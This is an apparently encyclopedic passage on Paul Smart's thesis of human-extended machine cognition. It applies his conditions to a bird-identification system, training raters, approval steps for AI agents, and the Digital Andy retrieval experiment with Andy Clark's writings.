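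Developers also train language models on human ratings. Often, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The raters are scaffolding for the finished model's answers. But learning would also count as cognitive if it happened in a person's head, so by Smart's test we can ask about the learning process instead, and a rater who responds during training takes part in that process. Whether this is HEMC depends on who directs the exchange. The control condition fails if the developers decide which answers the raters see. If the training software picks the comparisons it would learn most from, as the software behind Herd It picked its music, the raters could be components of the machine's learning.

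Smart does not take this step, which would change his verdict on Herd It. The players would be components of the software's learning and also scaffolding for its later labelling. They can be both because learning and labelling are separate processes that happen at different times.

### Components and overseers

Users of the live bird system act as components of it when they answer its questions. The software weighs their answers as evidence and can discount them. In one of the researchers' examples, users called a white belly red and made two other mistakes about the bird's colours, but the software still named the species correctly. Users also oversee the system, because the session ends when they accept a species, whatever probability the software has given it.

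People now do both jobs for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Suppose an agent must get a person's approval before it makes a payment. By Smart's substitution argument, this person looks like a component, because an automatic check that gave the same approvals and refusals would count as part of the system. The argument is therefore not enough to distinguish components from overseers, which also requires the control condition. If the agent cannot pay without approval and cannot choose to skip the request, the person controls that step. If the agent asks only when it is unsure, and treats the reply as one more piece of evidence, the person is a component, even if they click a button marked "approve".

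Engineers use the phrase "human in the loop" for both arrangements, but a good design for one can be a bad design for the other. The bird software asks as few questions as it can and chooses ones that reduce its uncertainty. This is a sensible way to use a person as a component but a bad way to use an overseer, who is most needed when the machine is confident and wrong. In the example with four species, suppose the software gives A a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally, but the bird is really D. The entropy is only about 0.1 bits, so no question can be expected to provide more information than that, and a system that asked only questions it rated as informative enough would probably ask none.

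Overseeing the software also takes different knowledge from answering its questions. Anyone can report the colour of a bird's belly, but the novices often could not tell that the software had offered them the wrong sparrow. eBird, a website where birdwatchers record their sightings, gives its users the overseer's role, which they can perform only as well as they know birds. It encourages them to consider Merlin's suggestion, check it against a field guide, and keep their own identification if they still disagree.

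A person who is a component of a process, by contrast, need not know what the process is for. Smart raised this as an ethical worry in 2017, asking whether machines might control people as factory machines once did, and whether it is right to build people into processes they would find unacceptable if they knew about them. He also mentioned the unpaid "digital labour" of people whose online activity makes money for technology companies.

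All these worries, apart from the one about unpaid labour, would also arise if an agent hired someone. Suppose an agent planning a delivery pays a person nearby to measure a gate. The agent decides that it needs the measurement, finds someone to take it, and uses the result in its plan. This fits the Principle of Ecological Assembly better than the bird system does, because the agent itself recruits the person. If it paid the same person to carry the parcel, that would not be HEMC, since carrying a parcel is not a cognitive process. If it paid a transport planner to work out the whole route, the planner would do most of the thinking and deserve most of the credit, and it would be more natural to say that the agent had taken advice. If a user is directing the agent closely, the agent and the person at the gate might both be extending the user's cognition.

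In the table below, the verdicts on the bird system and the recommender are Smart's. The others apply his conditions to cases he did not consider. The agent that hires someone is the imaginary one just described.

| Case | Is the process cognitive? | Are people among its parts? | Is the machine in control? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird system | Yes | Yes, when they answer questions | Yes for Smart, though users start and end the live sessions | HEMC (Smart's verdict) |
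| Recommender | Yes | No, their choices only supply data | Yes, over the recommendations | Embedded cognition (Smart's verdict) |
| Writers of a language model's training text | Yes | No, they finished before the model answered | No, developers choose the text | Scaffolded cognition (applied) |
| Rater queried during training | Yes, both learning and answering | In the learning only | Only if the software chooses the queries | Scaffolding for the finished model, possibly HEMC during learning (applied) |
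| Person who approves an agent's actions | Yes, deciding whether to act | Yes, by the substitution argument | No, if the agent must ask and must obey | Overseer, so not HEMC (applied) |
| Person whom an agent consults or hires | Yes, if the agent needs information or judgement | Yes, while they supply it | Yes, if the agent chooses whom and what to ask | HEMC for a narrow question, doubtful for a whole task (applied) |

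## How the idea was received and what Smart argued later

Philosophers and AI researchers seem to have taken little notice of Smart's 2018 paper. The lack of any known sustained rebuttal doesn't show that they agree with it, because hardly any of them seem to have discussed it at length.

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019), a paper about how AI extends people, cites HEMC in a single sentence. It defines a cognitive extender as something outside a thinker that improves the thinker's cognition, where the improvement disappears if the extender does. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that the definition doesn't require the thinker to be human, so an AI system could have extenders too, including people. They mention HEMC at this point, then return to extending humans.

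One of their distinctions is still useful for HEMC. Someone who gives translation software a whole novel has outsourced the translating, whereas someone who works through the novel with the software, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its mistakes, has extended their own ability to translate. We could apply the same distinction when a machine relies on a human. A program that sent the whole novel to a human translator would have outsourced the job, while one that sent only a single idiom might count as extended.

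However, Hernández-Orallo and Vold also write that the software's lack of autonomy is crucial, since otherwise the case would be collaboration. People are autonomous, so this rule, read strictly, would make HEMC impossible. Hernández-Orallo and Vold can't mean it that strictly, because they accept that a parent can extend a child's cognition. Perhaps the rule concerns only whether the helper acts autonomously within the task, which is close to Smart's control condition.

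Later writing on AI and the extended mind also tends to be about AI extending people, as in *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) and the book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). The book adds that if a tool is part of someone's mind, it is part of that person, just as their ear is. Smart could not accept the equivalent claim about machines, because his account requires the people to stay outside the machine.

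### Minds without humans at the centre

Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, come closer to Smart's subject, though they do not cite him. They ask whether an AI could be morally responsible for what it does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued that artificial agents can be accountable for harm but not fully responsible for it, because they have no mental states. Pellegrino and Garasic think that he conceded this too quickly. They argue roughly as follows:

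1. Having a mind is enough for moral responsibility.
2. Minds extend beyond brains and depend on systems that include parts of the environment.
3. There is no substantial difference between a cognitive system made up of a brain and its surroundings and one made up of an AI and its surroundings.
4. So AIs can have minds, and can be morally responsible.

They present this argument as depending on the extended mind being right, but step 3 still needs more support than they give it. They ask why an object that plays a cognitive role in a system with a brain could not play the same role in a system without one. One answer is that Otto's notebook plays its role only because Otto can read it. The extended mind shows at most that some parts of a mind need not be biological, and it doesn't follow that all of them could be artificial. Pellegrino and Garasic also appeal to functionalism, but that would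 support step 3 without the extended mind.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) list Pellegrino and Garasic's paper alongside Smart's as work on extended artificial intelligence (EXAI), their term for an AI system whose processing includes resources outside it, human or not. But Pellegrino and Garasic attribute the mind to the whole system, whereas in HEMC it belongs to the machine, which is only one part of the system. By Smart's distinction, Pellegrino and Garasic's cases look more like distributed cognition than extended cognition.

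Facchin and Leonetti (2024), in *Extended animal cognition*, complain, much as Smart does, that philosophers define extended cognition in terms of agents in general but apply it only to humans. They count three exceptions, which deal with spiders, slime moulds and plants, but do not count Smart's 2018 paper on machines.

Facchin and Leonetti themselves argue that if human cognition extends, so does the cognition of many animals that use the same strategies. People, for example, make rapid eye movements to point the sharp centre of their vision at whatever they need to see, and Clark and others treat these movements as part of the thinking they support. Pigeons bob their heads, which gives them information about depth. Facchin and Leonetti conclude that if eye movements extend a person's cognition, head-bobbing extends a pigeon's.

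This argument gives Smart only limited support, because a pigeon is still an organism with a brain, which is consistent with Clark's claim that cognition is centred on the organism. Facchin and Leonetti also say they chose animals partly because people doubt animal cognition less than robot cognition. Smart, Clowes and Clark cite them and ask why philosophers who are willing to include spiders and slime moulds should exclude an intelligent machine. The obvious answer is that people doubt whether machines have cognition at all.

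### Extended swimming

Smart (2024), in *Extended X*, tries to get round that doubt with what he calls the dispositional hypothesis. A disposition is a property that a thing shows in the right conditions, such as an ability or a tendency. On Smart's hypothesis, a process is extended when:

1. we ascribe a disposition to some entity,
2. a mechanism realizes the exercise of that disposition, and
3. some of the mechanism's components lie outside the entity's borders.

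For the extension to be *cognitive*, the disposition must also be cognitive. Long multiplication qualifies because we say that the person can multiply, and the mechanism that lets them do so includes the paper. Otto's belief about the museum also qualifies, since such beliefs are dispositions. The account therefore covers both extended processes and extended beliefs, which philosophers had often treated separately.

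If the disposition doesn't have to be cognitive, the hypothesis applies to much more than minds. The bluefin tuna swims more efficiently than its body alone would allow because it draws energy from swirls in the water, some of which it makes with its tail. The ability belongs to the tuna, but the mechanism behind it includes the surrounding water. Smart counts this as extended swimming, whether or not swimming is cognitive.

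Chalmers had proposed a different account in 2019, on which outside things can become part of a subject's cognition through the subject's sensorimotor interaction with them (roughly, perception and action). Smart objects that it is hard to say what makes an interaction sensorimotor, especially for software on a server. An account that doesn't mention perception or action therefore suits HEMC better.

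Under the hypothesis, the bird system's process is extended if the ability to identify birds belongs to the software and the mechanism includes a user who describes the bird. This holds whether or not the process is cognitive. Smart notes that someone could deny that any computer system is cognitive and still accept that some are extended.

This eases the dispute over machine cognition, but it also weakens the thesis. The claim that people can be components of an extended computation is much less surprising than the claim that they can be part of a machine's thinking, and people who design human computation systems may feel they already knew it. It also doesn't resolve Rupert's objection, because a sceptic can still say that the user merely helps the software, just as the water merely helps the tuna to swim.

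For readers who want to keep the word "cognitive", Smart suggests that a process is cognitive if it is the exercise of an ability that we are content to call cognitive. People recognised such abilities, he says, long before they knew much about their mechanisms. But his suggestion is very close to the inference from task to process that Adams and Aizawa reject. Smart also admits in a footnote that it leaves open what makes an ability cognitive.

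The hypothesis depends heavily on which entity has the ability. Smart suspects that Clark would credit the whole system of person, pen and paper with the ability to multiply. Smart prefers to credit the person, partly because the larger system exists only during the calculation, and we say that people can multiply even when they aren't doing it. The same reasoning supports crediting the bird software, which still exists after its users log off.

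But Smart also writes that what matters is that we attribute the ability to the individual, "rightly or wrongly". If so, whether a machine's cognition is extended could depend on how people happen to talk about the machine. In a footnote, he suggests a stricter rule, which he calls the causal constraint, that the entity must help bring about the mechanism through its own behaviour. He does not develop this rule, but a similar requirement decides the main case in *ChatGPT, extended*.

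### Digital Andy

That case is Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark, one of the paper's three authors. Other researchers had already made a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further, on his writings. Smart and colleagues instead gave an unmodified model Clark's writings to consult, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

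They collected 58 publications, including seven books, with about 980,000 words in all. They cut the text into pieces and stored each piece in an online database with a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the following happens:

1. A separate program, the Digital Andy App, obtains a list of numbers for the question.
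2. The App fetches the pieces of text whose numbers are closest, either 20 paragraphs or five longer sections.
3. The App puts these into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use them.
4. The App sends the prompt to the model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and tells it to impersonate Clark.
5. The model writes an answer, which the App displays.

The model clearly resembles Otto with his notebook, because it gets Clark's views from a database and nobody has changed its internal settings to include them.

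Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions in four conditions, two with retrieval and two without. The table shows the results for two of the questions, one about Otto and one about Clark's cat, Lolo.

| Text retrieved | Told to impersonate Clark? | "Who is Otto?" | Did it know about the cat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Yes | Correct | Yes |
| Sections | Yes | Correct | No |
| None | No | Said that the name was Germanic | No |
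| None | Yes | Correct | No |

The authors themselves informally judged the model's first answer to each question and found the answers with retrieval better overall. The comparison is rough, but the philosophical argument does not depend on a precise one.

### The redundancy problem

Smart and colleagues were surprised that just telling the model to impersonate Clark, without giving it any of his writings, made its answers much better and sometimes nearly as good as those with retrieval (last row of the table). The model had presumably learned about Clark's work in training, so, unlike Otto, it seemed to be looking up information it already had. They call this the redundancy problem.

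They answer it by changing the story about Inga, whose memory is sound. Suppose she looks up the museum in a notebook anyway. If the entry guides her just as Otto's guides him, it is hard to see why her unused memory should make a difference. Similarly, someone who could multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still do it on paper, and the paper is no less involved. This seems right, because what matters is the process that takes place, not others that could have.

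The reply works only if the model uses the retrieved text. Smart and colleagues give two reasons to think it does. The model sometimes mentioned the "retrieved information" even though the prompt told it not to, and without retrieval it failed to connect the Dark Room Problem (a puzzle about why creatures that minimise surprise don't stay in a dark room) with Clark's work on the brain as a predictor of its own input. The answer about Lolo seems better evidence than either. The model had information about the cat only when it received paragraphs, and the top result in the App's record of the search was a paragraph mentioning Lolo.

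The problem comes from Clark's fame, so a database of unpublished writings would avoid it. But a defender of embedded cognition can accept all of this, because it shows only that the text influenced the answers.

### The agency problem

Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the App starts the database search, selects the text and passes it to the model, which only receives it. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem.

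They add that all the processing begins and ends with the App, so we could just as well say that the model is part of the App's extended processing as that the App is part of the model's. They therefore conclude that Digital Andy is not an EXAI system. In a footnote, they say that they do not all agree on how much the agency problem matters, and that the text gives the lead author's view. The conclusion is therefore Smart's, and we can't assume that Clark shares it.

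Smart and colleagues also put the problem to Digital Andy, in a version where someone called George retrieves information for Otto. It replied that Otto's mind could still be extended. They accept that this might be true if George were responding to Otto's requests or anticipating his needs, but the App does neither for the model.

One could object that people often remember things without trying to, as when a smell brings back a kitchen, and we still count those memories as theirs. By the Parity Principle, then, it should not matter that the text arrived without a request from the model. Smart could reply that the trigger for an involuntary memory is at least partly in the person's own brain, whereas the App is outside the model.

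But whether the App is outside Digital Andy depends on what the name refers to. Smart and colleagues first use it for the model together with the retrieved text, and later for the model alone. If it referred to the model and the App together, Digital Andy would search for the text itself, in a database still outside it, and the agency problem would disappear. The verdict therefore depends on where the machine's borders are, which Smart's 2018 account also left open.

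### Models that look things up for themselves

Smart and colleagues think that other language models avoid the agency problem. In active RAG, a model can answer from its internal memory or call for a search. It makes a first attempt, and if the probabilities it gives to the words suggest that the answer will be poor, it searches a database and uses the result. This also deals with redundancy, since the model consults the database only when its own memory seems likely to fall short.

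Other models can use many kinds of tools. Floridi and Chiriatti reported in 2020 that GPT-3, an early language model, could solve x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000. They advised people to do their sums with a phone app. Smart and colleagues reply that a person with an app is relying on outside help too, so a model might as well do the same. Their example is ChatGPT connected to the mathematics software Wolfram Mathematica. They also note that ChatGPT had begun to search the Web without being explicitly told to.

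Another program still has to run the search, but this need not matter. Otto's hands turn the pages of his notebook, but the important thing is his decision to look. A model that writes its own search request, and can follow it with another, is in a similar position. Active RAG is a less clear case if a surrounding program starts the search whenever the model's probabilities fall below a level the developers set. The model's uncertainty then triggers the search, but it is harder to say that the model decides to search.

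Digital Andy consults a database rather than a person, so the verdict on it does not settle the question of HEMC. The two cases share only the question of control. Under the standard that Digital Andy fails, a user might be part of the model's processing if the model requests a fact from them, but not if they paste it into a prompt unasked.

In Smart's main example from 2018, the bird software calls on its outside resource itself, which Digital Andy's model never does. But users start and end the live sessions, much as the App starts and ends Digital Andy's processing. If control over starting and ending were decisive, the bird system would also fail, as would nearly every model that answers questions, including those that use tools. Smart would do better to base the agency problem on which part of the system calls on the outside resource, since the bird software and the tool-using models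 both pass that test.
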